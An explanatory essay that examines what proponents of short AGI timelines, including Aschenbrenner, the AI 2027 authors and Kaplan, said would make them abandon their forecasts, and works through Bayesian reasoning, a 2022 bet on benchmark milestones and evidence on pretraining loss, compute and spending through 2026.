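# What scaling proponents said would make them abandon short AGI timelines

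## The forecasts, and what a condition for giving them up must contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Researchers have long disagreed about when it will arrive, and they call their forecasts "timelines". Some of them, including the heads of the largest AI companies, have short timelines, meaning that they expect AGI within a few years of making the forecast. Their main reason is the scaling hypothesis, the view that more computing power ("compute"), more data and larger models will lead to AGI with modest changes of method.

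A forecast of a short AGI timeline is easier to assess if the forecaster has named in advance a refutation condition, meaning an observation that would lead them to abandon the forecast or lengthen the timeline. Explicit conditions are rare, so it matters exactly what each person predicted and what a condition must contain for anyone to apply it.

The scaling hypothesis grew out of measurements of language models' errors. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and researchers score its errors on fresh text with a number called the test loss. Around 2019, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked how much more data and larger models helped. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) recalled finding trends "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy". These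 trends, known as scaling laws, are power laws in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses that the improvement is steady but the compute needed for each further step rises steeply. With an exponent of −0.05, for example, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

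### Who predicted what

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He bases the forecast on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Over the longer run, training compute had grown by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again. Aschenbrenner expected the product of the two, "effective compute", to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. That would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes such as tool use and longer reasoning that let a model use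 abilities it already has.

The second forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that narrates the coming years almost month by month. In it, a fictional company's coding agents take over AI research in 2027 and set off rapid progress to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had also worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. The group wanted its claims to be concrete and quantitative so that people could check years later who had been right. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supplied much of the arithmetic.

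Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years. Amodei has been the most specific. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that a model that seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In January 2025 he forecast a more capable system, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, and thought it most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Ord quotes this statement in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Two months later Anthropic gave the US government much the same dates for what it calls "powerful AI".

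These people were not all predicting the same thing, and the milestones need definitions.

- A superhuman coder, the milestone in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement, is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only far faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its compute the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.
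- An Automated Coder (AC) is a simpler milestone that the same group adopted later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project (2026) kept essentially that definition in August, specifying the leading company.
- TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the AI Futures Project means when it says AGI.
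- Powerful AI, in Anthropic's sense, matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and works alone on tasks that last days or weeks.

The table sets out the early forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | By when | Probability stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | Two or three years | None ("could happen") | Dwarkesh Podcast |
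| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | None ("strikingly plausible") | Situational Awareness |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | None ("most likely") | Forethought |
| Altman and Hassabis | By April 2025 | AGI, with no definition attached | Within five years | None | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
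| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | 2028 | 50% | AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | 2031 | 50% | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 50%; 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 50%; 80% interval from 2026 to 2040 | Lifland and Jurkovic |

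Only the AI 2027 group gave probabilities for its dates. The phrase "strikingly plausible" could mean a probability of 25% or 70%, and if 2027 passed without AGI, that would be much stronger evidence against 70% than against 25%. Amodei came closest to giving a probability in February 2025, when he wrote that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. The 2030 date is easier to test than the earlier ones because "almost certainly" implies a very high probability.

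### The most likely year and the median

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that the year in the title had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls later than the mode because forecasts of this kind have a long right tail, since a technology can arrive decades later than expected but no earlier than today.

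The choice was also practical. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing but had slipped to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it, and that moving the plot by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

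The gap between a forecast's mode and median can be wide. Ord describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026 for the arrival of TED-AI. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so anyone with that forecast should expect the most likely year to pass without TED-AI. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old modal year with newer figures that were closer to medians, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

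Evidence can still count against the forecast, but these points limit what we can conclude from a single uneventful year. Ord worries that the public reacts in the opposite way, because people tend to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining.

### Three claims that evidence could refute

A short AGI timeline combines several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. The strongest claim is that AGI, under some stated definition, will arrive by a given date. A weaker claim is that present methods will eventually lead to AGI. An even weaker claim is that more compute will keep improving models on whatever measure the scaling laws track.

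A missed date gives little evidence about whether scaling works. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasoned that if scaling keeps delivering better and more general models, AI that automates most cognitive labour could come by 2040 or much sooner, and that otherwise the path looks much longer. Someone who accepts this argument could see 2030 pass without AGI and still consistently believe in the scaling hypothesis.

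Conversely, the scaling laws could hold exactly as measured while AGI stayed out of reach. A critical essay in Fortune (2025) argues that what improves smoothly with scale is word prediction, which is different from comprehension. It also argues that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, much as Moore's law of computer chips arguably began to slow after decades. These objections need separate tests. If more compute stopped lowering the loss, that would support the objection about the trend. Support for the objection about comprehension would have to come from a case where loss kept falling but useful abilities did not improve.

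At Kaplan's talk, an audience member asked whether progress outside coding would depend on large numbers of people labelling data. Kaplan answered that there was always a laborious route: build more and more tasks, make them longer and harder, and train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for doing well. He called this the worst case and thought companies would pay for it if they had to. If he is right, a slowdown in the older kind of training would undermine a forecast that names a date, because the laborious route takes time, but the claim about method could survive because the route might still work.

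### The five parts of a usable condition

Suppose a forecaster says, "I would change my mind if progress slowed down." The forecaster would have to add five things before an outsider could apply this condition.

The forecaster must name a measurable quantity, because "progress" could mean test loss, exam scores, sales or the length of task that an AI can finish. They must also set a threshold for what counts as slow and a date for the check, since without a date they can always answer "not yet". Someone must be able to judge the result, preferably a person with access to the data and no stake in the outcome. Finally, the forecaster must say whether they would withdraw the forecast or only lengthen it, by how many years, and which of the three claims would be affected.

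The Automated Coder shows why it matters who judges whether a milestone has been reached. Its definition depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its programmers or give up its AI tools, a choice no company is likely to make in public. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update asked how anyone would know when the milestone had been reached. Outsiders could only infer it from hiring, employees' reports, or how much code the AI writes.

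That update also contains something close to a refutation condition. Some company researchers expected automated AI research soon, which the group counted as mild evidence for short timelines. The group added that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could reach an Automated Coder by 2029, this would be a pretty good reason to think it would not happen by then. The condition has a quantity (researchers' opinions), a threshold (nobody) and a rough consequence, but it has no date for the check and no agreed way to find out what several thousand employees believe. The threshold is also extreme, since a handful of optimists would be enough to keep the condition from being met.

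In the comments below the update, a reader asked which future events would change the forecast. Kokotajlo named a clear acceleration in the length of coding tasks that AI can do, a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding that looked set to pass the combined income of all software engineers. All three are measurable, at least in principle. But the only direction he specified was towards shorter timelines, and he gave no figure at which disappointing results would lengthen them. Aschenbrenner warned that progress would plateau if training data ran out and nothing new replaced it, which would be a reason to lengthen timelines, but he gave no date.

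### How far a sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule connects a sign to its consequence. It requires two probabilities besides the starting one: how likely the sign would be if the forecast were right, and how likely if it were wrong. Take a person who gives 60% to "fast", the hypothesis that AGI comes within a few years, and 40% to "slow". Suppose that a certain sign has a probability of 10% under "fast" and 50% under "slow". If the sign appears, the new probability of "fast" is

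(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%.

That one observation has turned a believer into a doubter. A vaguer sign, such as "some people are disappointed with the latest models", might have a probability of 30% under "fast" and 40% under "slow". The same calculation then gives 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53%, down from 60%. Although the sign pointed in the right direction, the person has learned almost nothing from it.

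The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is one to five in the first case and three to four in the second. A sharp condition also has to change the forecast whether or not the sign appears. If the sharp sign fails to appear, the probability of "fast" should rise from 60% to about 73%, while the absence of the vague one raises it only to about 64%. A forecaster who would count the absence of a stall as strong support for "fast" is therefore committed to counting a stall as strong evidence against it.

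The same arithmetic shows that the forecast's most likely year passing without TED-AI is only weak evidence against it. Under the distribution that Ord describes, Kokotajlo's view implies a 73% chance of no TED-AI by the peak in 2028. A sceptic might put the chance at 97%. Someone who starts with 60% on Kokotajlo's view and 40% on the sceptic's should end with about 53% on Kokotajlo's, which is as small a change as the vague sign produced. Better conditions have to concern developments that would almost certainly come well before AGI if timelines are short.

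### When the blame falls on execution

At the end of Kaplan's talk, the interviewer asked what empirical sign would convince him that the curve was changing. Kaplan called it a really hard question. He said he mostly uses scaling laws to find out whether a training run is broken, so if the laws seem to fail, his first thought is that "we've screwed up AI training in some way". The network's architecture might be wrong, there might be a hidden bottleneck, or the algorithms might have a numerical precision problem. He said it would take a lot to persuade him that scaling had stopped working.

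This is a reasonable habit for an engineer. Kaplan reported that over the previous five years, when scaling had seemed broken, the cause had many times been a mistake in how his colleagues were doing it. By then the laws had held over more than five orders of magnitude, and a trend with that record deserves some protection against one bad result. But the habit weakens any test of the trend, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose the sharp sign is a large training run that falls below the predicted curve, companies botch 40% of such runs whatever the truth about timelines, and a botched run looks just like a genuine break. The sign then has a probability of 46% under "fast" (10% for a genuine break, plus 40% of the remaining 90%) and 70% under "slow". Seeing it now lowers the probability of "fast" from 60% to only about 50%, instead of to 23%.

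The excuse becomes less plausible each time it is used. If three companies fell below the curve in separate runs, and a genuine break would affect all of them, the chance that all three had independently botched their training would be 6.4%. On the same assumptions, the probability of "fast" would drop to about 31%. So a forecaster who wants to allow for poor execution can openly say how many failures, at how many companies, or how many months without a repair, would make them stop accepting that excuse. Kaplan gave no such number. His answer also concerned only the empirical laws, not what he would conclude from a missed date for human-level AI.

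### Bets as commitments

People making a bet have to settle most of this beforehand, since neither side will pay on a vague outcome. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, offers on its *About Us* page at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. It also invites people who disagree with a forecast to find a bet, but leaves the parties to work out the terms.

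A bet from 2022 shows what working them out involves. In April of that year a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by listing seven events and betting that no more than one of them would happen in time:

- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams across many subjects;
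- a score above 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a single training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion;
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at close to human speed;
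- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the start of 2026, and odds of three to one in their own favour for the start of 2030. Benchmark scores counted only if a public document reported them and they were not obtained by cheating. In a dispute over the robot, the parties would ask the first author of the paper or video for a best judgement. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

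At the odds offered, Tomás B. could expect to gain only if he thought it more than 50% likely that two or more events would happen by 2026, and Helm-Burger needed more than 75% for 2030. One commenter objected that this did not contradict the original post, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently decline a bet that requires 75% on something else. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took its arrival seriously should think them much more likely than AGI itself. Other readers pointed out that people who expect AI to end or upend the world have little use for money that arrives afterwards. One remedy is for the sceptic to pay first and collect later if nothing has happened.

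Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December that year, both long before the earlier deadline. Barnett had concluded that he was very likely to lose, and he sharply criticized the thresholds when he explained why. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. He downloaded MATH only after a model had done unexpectedly well on it, and he judged that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight. In APPS, an incorrect program could pass all the tests. Training compute would have met the hardware condition just by continuing to grow at its existing rate. Of the seven conditions, he still thought he had been right about the one involving dishes.

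A sceptic can dismiss a success by saying the test was easy, just as a believer can dismiss a failure by blaming bad training. Barnett paid anyway, as the bet was meant to ensure.

The terms did not specify how the result should affect anyone's timeline. After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should accept the three-to-seven-year forecast, because a win for him would have counted as refuting it. Barnett disagreed. He said that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved in two years from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant a radical transformation of the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

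## Training data, compute and money: Aschenbrenner's conditions for a stall

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on quantities that outsiders can estimate, such as training compute, the efficiency of training methods, the supply of text and company spending. Any of these could fall short before the forecast date, so there are more chances to test his forecast early than if he had given only a year.

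### Adding up the orders of magnitude

The calculation in *Situational Awareness* starts with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold between the two models, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Better algorithms, which let a company reach the same performance with less compute, added another 1 to 2 OOMs. Effective compute therefore grew by about 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

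Aschenbrenner thought physical compute was very likely to grow by another 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, which meant a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs plausible, at $100 billion or more. He expected better algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. Combining the two, he expected 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5.

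That best guess is a little higher than the trends behind it imply. Half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms add up to only 4 OOMs in four years, or 10,000-fold growth. Reaching 100,000-fold requires either the larger cluster or the nearly five years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of the total because it is hard to measure on the same scale, but he thought its effect was similarly large. Human raters had liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. He expected the next big gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. Researchers had found that in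 the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra compute spent on thinking could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models followed the same rule, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute.

These numbers imply a test that Aschenbrenner did not state. A total below 3 OOMs by the end of 2027 would fall outside his range. It would also be at most two thirds of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and his case for AGI rests on a second jump as large as that one.

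### The four failures he named

Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner admits that his error bars are large and names four things that could go wrong. The companies might run out of data and find no way around the shortage. Unhobbling might stop early, leaving "merely expert chatbots". The long trends might break. Or deep learning, the neural network method behind all these systems, might actually stop improving after many false alarms that it had.

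He explains the first danger, the data wall, in the most detail. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Under the scaling laws he relies on, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times as much compute needs 10 times as much text. Starting from Llama 3, that would be 150 trillion tokens, or five passes through the deduplicated web. A thousandfold increase in compute would need about 470 trillion tokens, or roughly 16 passes, and research he cites found that the benefit falls rapidly to nothing after 16 repetitions. On these rough figures, the data wall lay at the upper end of the growth he thought plausible, and the shortage of text would affect models well before that.

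Aschenbrenner thought companies would probably overcome the shortage of training data with synthetic data (text written by models) and reinforcement learning. He cited AlphaGo as a precedent, a Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. But he also saw "a very real chance" of a stall. In that case, he thought language models might matter as much as the internet without becoming AGI.

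The table applies the earlier criteria to his four failures. He named no judge for any of them.

| Failure | Quantity | Threshold | Date | Consequence he stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data wall holds | Gains from more training as fresh text runs out | A "plateau", with no figure | None | Large effects on society, but no AGI |
| Unhobbling stops early | How much work a model can do alone | A chatbot instead of a coworker | 2027, by implication | None |
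| The trendlines break | OOMs a year | None | None | None |
| Deep learning hits a wall | None | None | None | None |

The data wall comes closest to a usable condition because Aschenbrenner describes how it would cause a stall and what would follow. Even so, someone who saw weak results in 2025 could not have told from the essay whether progress had plateaued or had only paused for a year until the next method arrived. The last two entries are so general that almost any disappointing result could be counted as meeting them or be explained away.

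### More specific numbers in an interview

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essays in June 2024, Patel asked for a year-by-year account. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to draw 100 megawatts in 2024, 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. The 100-gigawatt cluster would cost a trillion dollars and use more than 20% of US electricity production. His best guess was that "true AGI" would come at around 10 gigawatts.

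This suggests another condition, that a company trains a model on a 10-gigawatt cluster and does not get AGI. The cluster's power is easy to measure because power plants are hard to hide. But the schedule puts that cluster in 2028, a year after the date in the essay, although Aschenbrenner said it might come sooner. He also told Patel in the same answer that compute was overrated.

Aschenbrenner's remarks about longer thinking are more useful. He called the difficulty of getting models to think at length a key question for the next few years, and said that in the world where timelines are short "it's not that hard". When Patel suggested that by "a while" he meant half a year, Aschenbrenner answered that it could take between six months and three years. Together these remarks come close to a refutation condition, under which his short timelines would be wrong if models still could not plan,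 notice their mistakes and keep working by June 2027.

They passed this test early. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to raise a model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no further pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model abilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Forecasters who would have treated failure here as evidence against short timelines should treat these results as evidence for them.

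### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner attached dates to only one of his warnings, in an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust". He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on one decade, but changed his mind when he decided that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. If nobody knows how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, it is most likely to arrive when effective compute is growing fastest. He expected growth of more than 10 orders of magnitude in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law at its fastest gave 1 to 1.5 a decade.

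Aschenbrenner argues that the pace of AI progress cannot last because each source of growth is a one-time gain. Companies have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or more, and an economy growing at 2% a year cannot support spending that keeps multiplying for long. Chip designers have made large gains by specialising their chips for AI, but once the chips are fully specialised, their progress will return to its ordinary rate. The research workforce has also grown quickly, but it cannot keep doing so once most of the talented people work on AI. He therefore concluded in June 2024 that if the scale-up did not produce AGI in the next 5 to 10 years, AGI "might be a long way out".

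An invented example shows how much the slowdown matters. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 20 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely, and effective compute grows by 1.25 OOMs a year for the eight years to the end of 2030. That adds 10 OOMs, so the chance of AGI by then is 50%. If AGI has not arrived, the requirement lies between 10 and 20 OOMs, and the median requirement is another 5 OOMs away. At the old pace, those 5 OOMs take four years, and the median arrival date moves from 2030 to 2034. If growth slows to 0.25 OOMs a year, they take 20 years, and the date moves to 2050.

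A decade without AGI should therefore change Aschenbrenner's forecast a great deal, which makes this a real condition for lengthening a timeline. It includes a window (2029 to 2034), a direction for the change, and a definition of AGI, which for him means AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Meeting the condition would not refute the scaling hypothesis, because in the example AGI still arrives by scaling, only decades later. The condition also gives no early warning, because the only evidence it uses is the absence of AGI, and a person could wait until 2034, seven years past the original date, without having to concede anything.

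Aschenbrenner's reasoning suggests an earlier sign, though he did not propose it. If spending, chip improvement and hiring all slowed in, say, 2028, before AGI arrived, the "long, slow slog" he describes would already have begun.

### The pretraining slowdown

The first serious evidence for a stall came within months. By late 2024 several companies were reportedly getting less than they had hoped from larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Aschenbrenner had opened his chapter by quoting Sutskever on models that "just want to learn". A year later Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning. He also said he doubted that another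 hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI by itself.

At the time, outsiders could not check such statements against the companies' own measurements. OpenAI published some in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share their models' log-perplexity as a basis for safety standards. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the test loss used in the scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, finds the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over every token in the text, so a lower number means better prediction.

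OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unpublished code from the company's own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This means perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

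Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differs little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. On this evidence, the slowdown at OpenAI was real and lasted longer than most outsiders could have known.

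The curve has weaknesses. Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could hide real improvement unless OpenAI corrected for it. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year.

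In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the turn in early 2026 came when OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw calls this the explanation to beat but doesn't claim it is certainly true. Kaplan gave the same kind of explanation for apparent breaks in the scaling laws, that somebody had botched the training. If gw is right, the explanation was correct this time but took about two years to confirm, so a forecaster who had promised to give up on short timelines after 18 months without a fix would have done so too soon.

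The episode also shows that loss was a poor measure on which to base a condition about AGI. Between 2023 and 2025, loss at OpenAI stayed nearly flat while abilities improved quickly. This was nearly the opposite of what critics of scaling had worried about, which was that loss might keep falling while useful abilities stood still. Kaplan gives part of the reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

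The fall in loss during 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau caused by the data wall, at least for code. It does not show how OpenAI got past the data shortage, or whether the method will keep working. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, warn that if synthetic data turns out to have limited value, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They did not test whether its value is limited, and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

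### Spending ran ahead while training runs stayed small

Nathan Delisle audited Aschenbrenner's inputs in June 2025, a year after the essay. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written partly with AI, summarises the result. The pace of about 1 OOM a year was "roughly supported", with individual models scattered up to half an OOM above or below the line. The main figures as of mid-2025 were these:

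| Input | Aschenbrenner's path for mid-2025 | Public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100-class chips | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| AI investment in the year | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by the four largest US spenders, though not all of it for AI |
| AI chips shipped in the year | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| Share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3% to 2.9%, counting capacity under contract |
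| Gains from better algorithms | 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year |

Spending and electricity were close to Aschenbrenner's forecasts, but single clusters were two to three times smaller than he predicted. The estimate of algorithmic progress has such a wide range that his forecast was almost certain to fall within it. AI revenue was behind his forecast.

By 2026 investment was ahead of the path Aschenbrenner had forecast, and the two-year scorecard calls this forecast his most clearly vindicated claim. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile in which Stephen Witt writes that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget, as Aschenbrenner had predicted for 2027.

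Companies that spend ahead of schedule use up a one-time gain sooner, which brings the slow period closer unless another source of growth replaces it. The defence budget is about 3% of the US economy, so another tenfold increase in spending would take something like 30%. If spending has to supply most of the half OOM a year, it can keep growing at that pace for perhaps two more years.

Compute per training run followed a different trend. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has since said this total includes reinforcement learning. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, a model trained with 10^26 used only five times as much compute. Growth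 of half an OOM a year from March 2023 would have reached about 1.5 × 10^27 by December 2026, or 75 times as much as GPT-4.

A Claude model released in December 2026 with 10^26 operations would therefore be about 1.2 OOMs below the raw compute trend. In June 2026, the two-year scorecard proposed changing its verdict on scaling to "wrong" if the next generation of frontier models fell more than 1 OOM below the trendline, or if a major company publicly abandoned the scaling thesis. Many of Anthropic's models meet or nearly meet the first condition when measured by raw compute, but they may not when measured by effective compute.

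This is not yet a clear refutation, because Aschenbrenner's trend describes the largest training runs in the industry and Anthropic is only one company. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread as backslashN, notes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

### Whether better methods can rescue the count

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in abilities. On one reading, this vindicates Aschenbrenner, who had called algorithmic progress "dramatically underrated" and counted it equally with compute from the start. His scheme adds the two, so a surplus in one can offset a shortfall in the other.

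The surplus would have to be large. At one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, effective compute should have grown by about 3.75 OOMs between GPT-4 and December 2026. A model with five times GPT-4's compute gets 0.7 OOMs of that from hardware, so better methods must supply the other 3 or so. That is the top of the range Aschenbrenner gave for algorithms, and he allowed until the end of 2027 to reach it.

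Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure, because researchers usually infer it from the performance of models. When a model performs better than its compute would suggest, they credit the difference to algorithms. Measured this way, effective compute cannot fall behind as long as models keep improving. A refutation condition stated in effective compute therefore tests only whether models are getting better.

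One solution is to measure the efficiency of methods in separate experiments. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold. Over six years, that is 0.27 OOMs a year, about half of Aschenbrenner's rate.

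This evidence is inconclusive because the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Many improvements do more for larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at small scale and makes a very large run four times as efficient. The small experiments may therefore understate progress at the frontier. They also leave out whatever the companies have kept secret.

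Because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a company that never scaled up would miss most of them, which makes it harder to treat algorithms as a replacement for compute. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which needs it for experiments as well as for the final training run. The compute needed for experiments and for serving customers may partly explain how spending could exceed the forecast while training runs stayed below it.

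So the evidence supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of fast progress better than it supports his reason for confidence in it. He said the forecast required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". Compute suits that kind of extrapolation because a company can order chips and power years ahead, but it can't order a better training method. A forecast that depends mainly on methods can still be right, but its author has less reason to name a year. Anyone who wants to test such a forecast should say beforehand which trend they will test it against.

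### His forecast since then

Aschenbrenner has not lengthened his timeline in response to any of this, and his public statements have become bolder. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a 167-page letter to investors, dated 24 November 2026, in which Aschenbrenner argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years of progress in one. He also told the New Yorker that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life "still feels a little normal", a remark quoted at the top of ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*.

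Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bets on the growth of AI, so he has money at stake. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. A letter to its investors is partly an argument for keeping their money in the fund.

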